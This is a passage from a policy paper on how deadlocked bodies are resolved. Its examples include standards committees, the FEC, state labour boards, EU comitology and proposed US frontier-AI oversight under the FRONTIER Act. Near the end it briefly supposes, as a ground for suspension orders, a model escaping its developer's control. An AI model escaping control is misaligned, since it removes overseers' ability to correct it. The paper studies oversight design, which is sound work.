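| Stop work | 20 | 22 |

Some organisations had several voters, so even these figures do not show how many organisations were on each side. One of the chairs was unsure how to interpret them. John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog wanted the group to disband because it could not reach "a meaningful consensus". The W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, replied in effect that the web needed a standard and that no other organisation was likely to produce one.

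The group carried on for more than five years and finished the technical part. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines how a browser sends the signal and how a website can report its response, but does not require the website to stop tracking anyone. Too few companies had adopted the system to justify further work, and few planned to adopt it. The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 (Jia, 2019).

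Lowering the voting threshold would not have helped here. A majority can publish a voluntary standard over the objections of the companies that would implement it, but those companies can ignore it. Companies that oppose an AI standard are less free to ignore it if a law gives them a reason to follow it, as the AI Act does.

### Two video formats in every browser

In another dispute, IETF engineers found a way to avoid choosing between video *codecs*, which are methods of compressing and decoding video. They were writing standards for *WebRTC*, which lets people make video calls inside a browser. Two browsers can show each other video only if they share a codec, so the engineers wanted every browser to include at least one in common.

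The candidates were VP8, which Google promoted as free to use, and H.264, which many phones and other devices already supported but which carried patent fees. Gal's *VP8 and H.264 to both become mandatory for WebRTC* says the group had been deadlocked for years. At a meeting in Vancouver in November 2013, the chairs asked people to raise a hand for each codec they could live with and invited them to support both, according to the questions quoted by webrtcHacks. Stidolph (2014), in *WebRTC Video Codec Debate*, reported that the meeting still produced no consensus and that a later poll showed the group remained divided.

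A year later, a participant named Adam Roach proposed that browsers include both codecs. His proposal, set out in the IETF's *MTI Video Codec*, also required both in other WebRTC devices, but would drop one of them if the other became free of patent fees. Products in a looser "compatible" category could use any codecs.

The group discussed the plan in Hawaii in November 2014. According to the IETF's minutes, an Apple representative said Apple would not ship a technology while a patent holder was refusing to license it. Nokia had declared such a refusal for VP8. Other opponents argued that small devices lacked space for two codecs and that the market would settle on H.264 anyway. When the chair asked for hums, most people hummed for the proposal and fewer hummed against it, and the chair declared rough consensus.

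The chair, Sean Turner, then followed the procedure that Resnick describes. In an email quoted in Martin-Cocher's *confirming sense of the room* (2014), Turner listed each objection with the group's response and asked for any further issues by 19 December. Apple and Martin-Cocher, who worked for BlackBerry, still objected. Another participant, Bernard Aboba, predicted that companies would widely ignore the requirement.

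Turner answered the patent concerns briefly, pointing out that everyone already knew about them and that people in the room had supported the compromise anyway. This answer is weak by Resnick's standard, because Turner said that most people were willing to accept the risk but didn't explain why Apple should. But the decision lasted, and the IETF published the requirement in 2016. Apple added VP8 to its browser in 2019.

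Requiring both formats worked because a browser can support two codecs at moderate cost. In *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2011), Farrell and Simcoe list supporting several technologies at once as one of four ways to make products work together. The others are negotiating in a standards body, following a leading company, and letting the market decide, as the ultra-wideband group eventually did. An AI regulator could sometimes do what the browsers did by accepting either of two test methods or requiring a developer to run both, but not if one side wanted to release a model and the other wanted to ban it.

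### Europe's late AI standards

The AI Act's standards come from JTC 21, a joint committee that two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. Its members include companies, academics, trade unions and consumer groups, and it works with national standards bodies from 34 countries.

The standards were due by August 2025. That April, Euronews (2025) reported that the work would continue into 2026. A later presentation to governments through the Council of the EU projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, so companies could have had to comply before any standard was finished.

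According to the presentation, the delay arose partly because these standards are complex and the first of their kind, and partly because many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. Smith adds limited resources, a tight timetable and the need for agreement in a large, varied group. None of these explanations involves deliberate obstruction, but they come mostly from people inside the process, who have little reason to accuse their colleagues.

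The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) shows that the drafts were at very different stages in November 2025. A working group had agreed unanimously on the text for quality management (the procedures a company uses to keep its work up to standard), and public enquiry was open until 22 January 2026. The group on risk management was still considering requests to reopen parts of its text. Drafts on training data quality and on bias had not yet reached the working-draft stage, which their drafters hoped to reach in December.

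### The exceptional measures of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's committees postponed new projects that the Commission had not requested. In mid-October, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the boards also asked JTC 21 to let a small group of its active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would see these drafts for information and final comments before public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without a formal vote. They aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

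Both changes reduce the power of an objector. A member of a working group can no longer hold up one of the six drafts by refusing to agree to its wording. A national body also loses its last chance to vote on a revised text, because JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, after publication. A country that broadly liked a draft but had found a serious error could previously vote yes at the enquiry stage and rely on the experts to correct the error before the formal vote. Such a country may now have more reason to vote no.

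Some JTC 21 experts objected to the change. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people opposed it, and *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, described committee members' warnings that it could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary and pointed out that the public enquiry remained open to everyone. The chair of JTC 21 prepared a plan for carrying out the measures that took the experts' concerns into account.

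The objectors had a fair point about procedure, since commenting at the end of drafting usually gives people less influence than taking part in it. But the old process had already missed its deadline, and it was not equally open to everyone. Large companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years, while a small charity may struggle to send anyone. The European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave, received a complaint about the mix of experts on JTC 21 and the transparency of the standards organisations. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in the summer of 2025, before the boards acted.

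CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reported that the Commission again pressed for the "long-overdue" standards at a JTC 21 meeting in November. The faster process did not remove the delay. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several standards were expected only by April 2027, twenty months after the first deadline. On that timetable, companies will enter 2027 without a full set, and the Commission will still have to review the late standards before they provide any legal benefit.

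### The Commission's power to write its own rules

The AI Act provides for the possibility that standards might not arrive. Article 41 lets the Commission adopt *common specifications*, its own technical rules, if two conditions hold. First, the Commission must have requested a standard, and the request must have failed in one of four ways: no standards organisation accepted it, the standard is late, the standard does not follow the request, or the standard does too little to protect fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must list no suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect to list one "within a reasonable period".

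Representatives of the member states vote on the Commission's draft common specifications, under a procedure similar to the one the EU uses for genetically modified crops. Companies that follow the specifications gain the same presumption of conformity as those that follow a standard listed in the Official Journal. Companies that do not must show that their own methods are at least as good. If a suitable standard is later listed there, the Commission withdraws the overlapping specifications.

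This makes the Commission a fallback authority, much like the neutral party in Farrell and Simcoe's model, but with two differences. The Commission has its own views about what the rules should require, so people on JTC 21 who expect to like its version have a reason to hold out. Also, "a reasonable period" has no fixed length, so committee members cannot tell when they will lose control of the text and feel less pressure to finish. A date in the law would have worked better, though it might have pushed the Commission to write detailed rules before it had the expertise.

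By August 2025 the Commission could already have argued that the standards were late. CADE reported that the Commission instead began drafting guidelines to help companies manage without them. Guidelines are easier to issue quickly because they need no vote by member states, but they do not give companies a presumption of conformity.

### How late standards moved the law's own dates

Some governments wanted to freeze parts of the AI Act until the standards were ready, because companies lacked clear technical benchmarks. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk requirements. For uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, they would start six months after the Commission confirmed that adequate standards or other support existed, and no later than 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they would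 start twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028.

The proposal changed what committee members could gain from delay. When the law had fixed dates, a company that held up a standard risked having to comply without one. If obligations start only once the standard is ready, the company can postpone them by continuing to argue. The final dates limit this delay to sixteen months for the first group of systems and a year for the second. Without those dates, a private committee that needs broad agreement could have suspended part of an EU law indefinitely, with no member having to vote against it.

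If rules take effect on a fixed date before standards exist, large developers can hire lawyers and engineers to work out what a phrase such as "appropriate" accuracy requires, while small ones may give up or guess. National authorities might also interpret the same phrase differently. The case for waiting for standards is therefore stronger for ordinary high-risk software than for a system that could cause a disaster, where even a rough interim rule may prevent more harm than it causes.

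### What slow agreement can buy

Consensus gives experts in a technology a reason to share what they know, because they can expect the group to answer their objections rather than outvote them. Resnick argues that when a group settles a dispute by majority, people in later disputes take sides sooner and defend them harder. Companies are also more likely to adopt a standard they helped to write. This matters most when nobody can compel them to adopt it, and Do Not Track shows what can happen when companies walk away.

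Some of the delay also reflects limited knowledge. JTC 21 agreed fastest on quality management, where its experts could build on decades of similar standards for other industries. It was much slower on bias, where researchers have several mathematical definitions of fairness that a system generally cannot satisfy all at once. Voting quickly on a definition would not have given the choice a better basis. But companies and civil rights groups also want different things on bias, so conflicting interests could explain the same pattern.

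A committee can try to distinguish the two by asking each objector what evidence would change their mind. The ultra-wideband opponents answered that question in 2003, which is why their 2005 votes are so informative. The committee can run any test an objector names. If the objector names none, or still objects after the test succeeds, the chair has better grounds to move on. Asking the question would not have settled the codec dispute, because Apple had a clear condition that nobody in the room could meet.

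Even when members delay in good faith, some rule stays in force in the meantime. Delay over a wireless standard usually results in incompatible products, and customers can wait or choose one. In AI safety, developers may release several generations of models before a committee agrees on how to test the first. JTC 21 began its work in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, and in November 2025 it still had no working draft on bias. A body in that position can publish a limited interim standard on the points its members already accept, set a date for revising it, and keep debating the rest.

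## Courts, states and higher authorities as a fallback

A *fallback authority* is a court, state or higher official with the power to decide when the first body does not. For example, the European Commission can write technical rules for AI when a standards committee fails to. US election law gives judges and private complainants part of this role when the FEC is deadlocked. In 2025, New York and California tried to give the role to their own labour boards when the NLRB was short of members.

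### How a complainant can take over an election case

If the Federal Election Commission dismisses a complaint or leaves it undecided for 120 days, the complainant can sue the commission in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can only declare the dismissal or delay "contrary to law" and give the commission 30 days to correct it, not rule on whether the accused group broke the law. If the commission misses that deadline, the complainant may bring a citizen suit directly against the alleged offender.

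Giffords, a group that campaigns against gun violence, went through each of these steps, as Judge Wilkins recounts in *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). In 2018 Giffords and the Campaign Legal Center filed four complaints against two bodies linked to the National Rifle Association (NRA). Giffords sued the FEC in April 2019 for failing to act. The commission then lacked a quorum for 16 months of 2019 and 2020. In February 2021 a motion to find reason to believe that someone had broken the law failed because its 3–2 majority, with one recusal, was one vote short of the four needed. A motion to close the file also failed, 2–3, so the complaints stayed open.

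In September 2021 the district judge ordered the FEC to make a decision within 30 days. The FEC missed the deadline, and Giffords sued the NRA on 2 November. Giffords had needed more than three years to get permission to sue, and it still had to prove its case with its own lawyers and money. In 2024 the NRA asked the district court to cancel the orders that had let the suit begin. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the NRA's appeal on 4 September 2026 without deciding whether the orders were correct, because the NRA had never become a party to the case against the FEC.

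### Reasons for a tie, and the discretion exception

A judge reviewing a dismissal needs to know why the agency dismissed the complaint, but a 3–3 vote comes with no agreed reasons. In *Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee v. FEC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit required commissioners who blocked a case that the commission's own lawyers wanted to pursue to explain why, and courts came to treat their explanation as the commission's. The same court later declined to review the tied vote on Verizon's broadband petition, but Congress had expressly provided for review of FEC dismissals.

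A 2018 case weakened the rule considerably. The FEC had closed its file on the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity, an advertising group, after two tied votes. The three commissioners who blocked further action had explained that the group no longer existed, had no money and had nobody who could legally act for it, and that time was running out. The D.C. Circuit held 2–1 that these were matters of *prosecutorial discretion*, an enforcer's freedom to choose which cases to pursue, and that courts could not review them.

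Those reasons were practical, but in a 2021 case about another nonprofit, New Models, the commissioners gave legal reasons for their votes and also mentioned discretion. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reported that the court again split 2–1 and held that it could not review the decision because the commissioners had cited discretion.

In 2022, the full D.C. Circuit declined to reconsider that ruling in *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC*. Judge Rao defended the ruling on the ground that courts cannot review enforcement choices that belong to executive agencies, including the FEC. Judge Millett dissented, complaining that a minority of commissioners now had "a judicial-review kill switch", in a passage that the Campaign Legal Center (2024) later quoted to the court.

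Rao's position follows from *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which the Supreme Court presumed that judges should not review an agency's refusal to enforce. The presumption makes sense where an agency has more possible cases than staff. But Congress can override it, and a law that lets complainants challenge dismissals looks like an attempt to do so. Judge Pillard called review "the countermeasure to otherwise predictable deadlock", as quoted in a petition to the court by End Citizens United PAC (2024).

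The two sides also disagree about who has the discretion to drop a case. At most agencies, a single head or a majority decides, while at the FEC three of the six commissioners can. Two Republican campaign committees, the NRSC and NRCC (2025), argued that the law requires four votes to enforce but not to dismiss, so three commissioners may speak for the agency. The watchdog group CREW, in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington* (2026), answered that Congress wanted bipartisan agreement for dismissing a case as well as for pursuing one. The underlying dispute is about the default outcome of a tie. The members who blocked a case have made a decision, and can give reasons for it, only if the tie ends the case.

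Two complaints involving Rick Scott, a Republican who won a Senate seat in Florida in 2018, show that court review can depend on how commissioners word those reasons. The FEC reports that it split 3–3 in May 2021 on the complaints, which concerned Scott's campaign and a super PAC, then voted to close the file. The blocking commissioners explained one dismissal by the cost of an investigation and their backlog of cases, and the other by the law and the evidence. In January 2024, three judges refused to review the first dismissal but reviewed and upheld the second.

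The full court cancelled that judgment in October 2024 so that all its active judges could hear the case. At the hearing in February 2025, Judge Childs was "a little concerned that you could always inject prosecutorial discretion", according to a Law360 report that End Citizens United reproduced. The Campaign Legal Center's page *Opposing Special Interest Loopholes in Campaign Finance Law Enforcement* lists the case as active. Unless the full court overturns them, the 2018 and 2021 rulings remain binding, and commissioners can usually avoid review by adding a paragraph about scarce resources.

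Court review can still have some effect when judges do not find a legal error. In June 2025, a judge overturned the dismissal of a complaint about the group Last Best Place PAC because the commissioners' statement did not explain their reasoning well enough to assess (FEC, 2025). The judge did not find that the commissioners had misread the law.

### Whether a failed vote counts as acting

If commissioners do not close a file after a tie, the complainant has no dismissal to challenge and has to argue that the FEC failed to act. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Heritage Action for America v. Federal Election Commission* (2023) calls these lawsuits "delay suits". Democratic commissioners hoped for such suits when they stopped voting to close tied cases.

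The NRA (2025) argued that this route was never open to Giffords. It relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling that a failed vote on "reason to believe" is an act. On that view, the FEC had acted in February 2021, seven months before the judge ordered it to. CREW accepted that a failed vote may be an act but denied that it necessarily shows progress, and said the judge had known about the votes. The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes many campaign finance rules, told the court that private suits let complainants bypass limits Congress had placed on enforcement.

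If the NRA is right, commissioners can leave complainants with very little recourse, because courts cannot review a tied vote followed by closure if the blocking members cite discretion, and a tied vote without closure defeats the claim that the commission failed to act. But the worry about private suits is also reasonable, because they bypass the four-vote safeguard and many of the groups that file complaints have political aims. A judge must find the commission's conduct unlawful before complainants can sue the accused group directly, which filters out some weak cases but does not test whether that group did anything wrong.

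The loss of the FEC's quorum in 2025 made private suits easier to start in one respect. In a *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), the commission told a court that it could not authorise a defence against a new lawsuit. An agency that does not defend itself may lose by default. Court papers published by Justia show that this had already happened in a case about the group Iowa Values, and that a private suit followed. The commission also had too few members to vote again on Last Best Place PAC within the 30 days the judge had set, so it asked for a pause and submitted further statements of reasons. A group facing a complaint may therefore prefer a divided commission to one without a quorum.

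### When New York and California tried to replace the federal labour board

In 2025, while the NLRB lacked a quorum, New York lawmakers amended a state law that had left most private-sector workers to the federal board. The amendment let New York's Public Employment Relations Board (PERB) take their cases unless the NLRB "successfully asserts jurisdiction" through a federal court order, as Fisher Phillips' *Labor Power Agency Challenges NY Law* explains. This was not limited to periods without a quorum, so even a fully staffed NLRB would have had to go to court to keep its own cases.

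California's law, AB 288, was more closely tied to federal failure. It let workers take a dispute to the state's own PERB if, for example, the NLRB lacked a quorum or had a backlog (Mondaq, *Court Grants Partial Preliminary Injunction on AB 288 Enforcement*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *NLRB v. State of California*, 2025).

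The NLRB sued both states. When it filed the New York case on 12 September, it had too few members to decide any appeals, but its lawyers could still go to court without a quorum. It was therefore able to stop anyone else from ruling on workers' cases that it could not decide itself. Amazon brought its own suit a few days later, after a union had taken a charge against the company to New York's PERB, according to Mondaq's *Turning the Tide on the NLRB Trigger Bill*.

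| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| When the state board could step in | Unless a federal court order confirmed the NLRB's authority | When the NLRB had no quorum, had a backlog or otherwise could not act |
| First ruling | Blocked on 26 November 2025 | Mostly blocked on 26 December 2025 |
| Later ruling | Permanently blocked on 20 July 2026 | The December order was temporary |

The permanent order came in Amazon's case, as Eron and Gruttadaurio report in *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins New York State's Effort to Replace the NLRB* (2026). The NLRB then dropped its own suit because New York had agreed that the ruling bound the state in its dealings with everyone, not only Amazon.

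Both judges relied on *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not regulate conduct that federal labour law even arguably protects or prohibits. The NLRB (2025) told the New York court that Congress had wanted one national labour policy and had left it to the board to decide which cases to decline. Proskauer's *Halted Federal Judge Blocks Enforcement of California's Newly Enacted Labor Law* (2026) reports that Judge Nunley, who heard the California case, also worried that state and federal bodies would reach conflicting results. The worry was realistic, because the NLRB's regional offices had kept working for most of the time the board lacked a quorum.

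The bar on state action is harder to justify when the federal board can't issue a final ruling. Judge Komitee, who heard Amazon's case, reasoned that Congress must have considered a lost quorum when it wrote a quorum rule, according to Proskauer's *Halted Federal Judge Stops Enforcement of New York's NLRB Trigger Bill*. Congress may instead have assumed that presidents would fill the seats. Even so, a court that let states act whenever the NLRB couldn't would have had to invent the conditions, such as how long a vacancy must last and which body keeps a case when the quorum returns.

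An earlier dispute supports leaving that work to Congress. In the 1950s the NLRB declined to hear cases about many small employers. Utah's labour board heard one of them, but in *Guss v. Utah Labor Relations Board* (1957) the Supreme Court ruled that it had no power to do so, even though this left some workers with no board to hear their cases. Two years later Congress changed the law so that states could hear cases the NLRB had declined. The change did not cover cases that the NLRB wants to keep but has too few members to decide.

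According to CalChamber Alert's *US Court Largely Suspends California's New Labor Law* (2026), Judge Nunley allowed California's board to act only if the worker is no longer covered by federal labour law, the NLRB has expressly given up the case, or a court has stopped the NLRB from enforcing the law. The board may not step in just because the NLRB lacks a quorum. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2025) pointed out that workers would have nowhere else to go if the NLRB lost its quorum again. A federal AI law that overrides state rules could leave the same gap unless it specifies what states may do while the federal regulator cannot act.

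### When European governments reach no opinion

Under EU law, a deadlocked decision passes to a higher authority without a lawsuit. A company that wants to import a genetically modified crop or sell a pesticide ingredient first needs a scientific assessment from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The European Commission then drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of officials from the 27 member states.

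The committee can approve or reject the draft only by a *qualified majority*, at least 15 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. If neither side reaches one, the result is "no opinion". For decisions about health and safety, the Commission cannot then adopt the draft, but it can amend it or take it to an appeal committee of more senior representatives, who vote under the same rule. If they also reach no opinion, the Commission may adopt the decision on its own authority.

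An abstention does not count towards the majority needed to approve a draft or the majority needed to reject it. If at least four governments together representing more than 35% of the population abstain, the others can do neither, even if they all vote the same way.

EU committees seldom fail to give an opinion overall, but they normally do fail when the subject is genetically modified crops. In a 2015 review, the Commission acknowledged that it had authorised these products without a supporting vote from governments ever since the current rules for genetically modified food and feed took effect. The Commission counted 17 decisions in 2015 and 2016 that it had to make on sensitive products, including genetically modified crops and the weedkiller glyphosate, after governments reached no opinion.

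### Glyphosate in 2017 and 2023

Glyphosate is one of the world's most widely used weedkillers. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans, while the European Food Safety Authority concluded it was unlikely to cause cancer. Its EU approval was due to expire in June 2016. Governments reached no opinion on renewal, and the European Commission extended the approval by up to 18 months.

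The Commission then proposed a ten-year renewal, but cut it to five years after the European Parliament and several governments objected. A vote on 9 November 2017 again produced no opinion. In the appeal committee on 27 November, 18 of the 28 governments voted in favour, nine voted against and one abstained. The proposal narrowly passed because Germany had switched from abstaining to voting yes, so the governments themselves made the decision. The German agriculture minister, Christian Schmidt, had cast the vote over the environment minister's objections, and Chancellor Angela Merkel publicly rebuked him. Such disputes give coalition governments a reason to abstain.

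In 2023 the decision on renewing the EU's approval of glyphosate fell to the Commission. It had proposed a ten-year renewal after EFSA found no critical areas of concern, though EFSA also listed gaps in the data. Member governments reached no opinion on 13 October or in the appeal committee on 16 November, when 17 voted in favour, three voted against and seven abstained. The abstainers included Germany, France and Italy, which together have about 47% of the EU's population, so the other 24 countries could not have reached the required 65% even if they had all voted yes. The Commission renewed the approval on 28 November, less than three weeks before it was due to expire.

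### Who takes the blame

Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, complained in 2016 that governments were forcing the Commission to decide on glyphosate because they could not decide themselves. "That is not democracy," he told the European Parliament. A government that abstains can let a product onto the market without voting for it, and then blame the Commission. This tactic is safer because official records of these committees do not normally show how each country voted.

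In 2017 the Commission proposed to publish the votes and ignore abstentions in the appeal committee. Under that rule, the 17 governments that supported glyphosate in 2023 would have won the vote, since the three opponents had about 3% of the EU's population. The outcome would have been the same, but governments would have been responsible for it. Member states did not agree to the change, which would have required those that benefit from the present arrangement to vote against their own interest.

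The Commission's claim that it has no choice is only partly true. Under the general rule it "may" adopt a decision after two votes without an opinion, although the laws on particular products require it to decide within a reasonable time. It has sometimes failed to decide. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to have an insect-resistant maize called 1507 approved for planting. In 2013 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. The following year 19 of 28 governments opposed the maize and five supported it, but the opponents fell short of a qualified majority. The rules then in force called for the Commission to authorise the crop, but it did not do so then or after two more votes without an opinion in 2017.

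In 2015, a new EU law gave governments more direct responsibility for planting by letting each country ban genetically modified crops on its own territory for reasons such as farm policy or land use. More than half soon used it. National bans work for crops because a crop mostly affects the country where it is planted, but a government could not contain an AI model so easily once anyone could download it.

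### Speed, expertise and accountability

The Commission was by far the fastest of the three. It renewed glyphosate's approval 46 days after the first inconclusive vote, although years of scientific review came before that. Giffords needed more than three years to gain the right to start a lawsuit. The state boards might have been quick, since they already had staff and procedures, but federal judges stopped them before their speed could be tested.

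| | Courts | States | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the transfer | A complainant sues | The federal board cannot act, or has not secured its authority in court | Two votes without a qualified majority |
| Who decides | A judge, and only on the alleged violation if a private suit follows | A state board | The Commission |
| Main source of expertise | Evidence from the parties | Experience with public employees | EFSA's assessment |
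| Main weakness | Blocking members can avoid review | Federal law can forbid it | Governments can avoid responsibility |

The Commission's speed comes partly from having the expert assessment before anyone votes. A judge gets the evidence the parties choose to present, which can be enough to decide whether an advertisement needed a disclaimer but would be a poor basis for deciding whether a new AI model could help someone build a weapon. Judges can better check whether a regulator considered the test results and explained its decision, provided the regulator's members cannot avoid this review by citing their workload.

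Accountability is weakest where two bodies can blame each other. European governments blame the Commission, which blames the voting rules. FEC commissioners must at least sign their reasons for blocking a case, but no judge examines those reasons if they cite discretion. State officials would answer to their own voters, though a ruling against Amazon in New York could affect how the company treats workers elsewhere. The public has the best chance of knowing whom to hold responsible if the members of the first body record their votes and the fallback authority then publishes its reasons under its own name.

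## How current AI oversight bodies make decisions

Most public bodies that oversee advanced AI cannot tie, because their members do not vote. An official, or a department under one minister, decides what to test and what to do with the results. The main bills in the US Congress would set up the same arrangement. This avoids the tied votes that stopped the Federal Election Commission, but oversight then depends on whether that official is willing to act, whether anyone holds the post, and whether there are enough staff.

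### Institutes that test models but cannot stop them

The American safety institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce, and Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers voluntarily give both institutes access to new models. If the staff disagree about a result, their managers settle it. If the staff run out of time to test a model, or never start, the developer may release it anyway.

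Ministers can quickly redirect a government AI institute. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to match. The US Commerce Secretary renamed the American institute four months later, and neither change needed a board's approval.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law that would have strengthened CAISI. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, it authorised $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI pay experts more than normal government salaries. The law would have protected the institute's existence more than its independence, because the Commerce Secretary would have chosen the director.

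The United States has a second tester besides CAISI. A commentary by Bullock describes a White House order for a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test whether new models could help with cyberattacks. A second agency makes it more likely that someone will test a model, but a voluntary programme cannot make a developer wait for the result.

The European Union's AI Board has one representative from each of the 27 member states, who adopt the board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, or 18 votes if everyone takes part. The board mainly gives advice. The European Commission supervises the companies that make general-purpose models and can demand that they restrict or withdraw a model. It can still use these powers if the board splits, though it loses some guidance.

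Disagreement matters even less in purely advisory bodies. The United Nations has a scientific panel of 40 experts who write reports on AI, and several governments have formed a network of safety institutes to compare testing methods. Neither can give orders to a developer. The National AI Commission Act, a 2023 bill that Congress never passed, would have created a temporary advisory commission of 20 members divided equally between the parties. The commission could have tied as easily as the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but an advisory commission can publish both sides' recommendations and let Congress choose.

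### Release when testing runs late

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law requiring testing. Khan (2026) annotated the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

Under the blueprint, once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, it would evaluate the most capable models before their public release and recommend safeguards. The developer, not CAISI, would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked people, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

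Khan mainly objects that this rule works least well when CAISI is busiest. Suppose CAISI has three teams, each team needs 30 days per model, and the deadline is 60 days. CAISI can then test six models submitted on the same day, but if developers submit nine, three are released untested. This could happen without coordination, because competitors often release models at about the same time.

The rule resembles the deemed-granted rule that helped Verizon, but the developer gains less from a missed deadline. CAISI could never have refused permission, so the developer avoids only a published evaluation. Losing that evaluation still harms the public, because the blueprint relies mainly on publicity to put pressure on developers before release.

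OpenAI wanted a deadline because a government could otherwise hold back a model indefinitely by failing to hire testers. Khan accepts that keeping a single government censor out of release decisions is a legitimate aim, but points out that holding a company liable after a catastrophe cannot undo it. Khan suggests either matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In the example above, 30 more days would be enough to test all nine models. But if models keep arriving faster than the teams can test them, extensions only make the queue longer.

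More money would not immediately end the shortage. Khan thinks that $100 million a year would buy enough computing power for evaluations, but that CAISI would struggle to match AI companies' salaries and to build secure facilities for classified work. The blueprint also relies on private assessors, and few exist. Khan argues that because there are only about five leading developers, government staff might be able to assess them sooner and more independently.

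### A new office with a long list of duties

Obernolte and Trahan replaced their June draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a narrower bill on the most capable models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill has three sponsors from each party and went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules after taking public comments, without a vote. Three sets of rules, due within 180 days, would cover what developers' safety plans must contain, how private assessors get a licence, and which changes to a model or safety plan trigger new duties. The Under Secretary would also receive accident reports and keep a register of large developers.

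The FRONTIER Act would give its implementing office many duties but very little support. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the office's only basis in the bill is a single line in the definitions. The June draft gave CAISI money and special hiring powers, but the July text has no equivalent. Developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of the register.

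The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote and so could fill a vacancy within days, whereas the FEC waited nineteen months for new commissioners. But the Secretary could just as easily replace an Under Secretary who wrote rules the White House disliked. A commission would once have offered more protection against this, but that advantage has been much smaller since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

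If the Under Secretary did nothing, only some of the bill's duties would be delayed. Large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would still have to publish a safety plan within a year of the bill's passage. The bill lists the topics the plan must cover, so this duty does not depend on new rules. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor to check whether they were following their plans.

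The more demanding check is an independent assessment of whether a developer's precautions are good enough. It applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. This duty starts no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first assessor with room for a client. The delay is understandable, because developers need licensed assessors to hire, but an unwilling official could easily block the strongest routine check in the bill by never licensing one. Congress could instead set a date after which government staff would do the assessment if nobody had a licence.

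With the register, by contrast, the Under Secretary's inaction could stop every large developer if the bill is read literally. After a year, no large developer may develop or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement in a form that the Under Secretary prescribes, and the bill does not specify what happens if the Under Secretary does not prescribe a form. A court would probably avoid a reading that stops every large developer.

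Even a working assessor depends on the Under Secretary, who decides when the corrections it recommends are compulsory. Assessors must report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer has fourteen days to reply, and the assessor then has a week to judge whether the reply is adequate. A developer that fails to reply can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but the bill does not clearly penalise one that replies and declines to make the corrections.

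The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Raising it makes sense if ordinary models come to need more than 10²⁶ operations. But developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, and only Congress could extend the law to cover a dangerous model trained below the threshold.

### Suspending a model for 45 or 90 days

The bill would give its strongest power to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an *imminent catastrophic risk*. This means a present or impending danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must come from certain causes, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. An order could cover a model the company uses only internally. The Secretary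 would have to consult the Under Secretary but could act without the Under Secretary's agreement.

The Secretary starts by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Before the order, the developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. The order lasts no more than 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days of the request. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding for each renewal.

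Under these deadlines, one late decision could allow the release of a model that everyone in the department considers dangerous. Suppose that on day 10 a developer asks for a hearing. The decision is due by day 40, and the provisional order ends on day 45, which leaves five days to issue a final order. If the hearing decision comes on day 46, the Secretary can no longer issue a final order, because the bill allows one only while a provisional order is in force. The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

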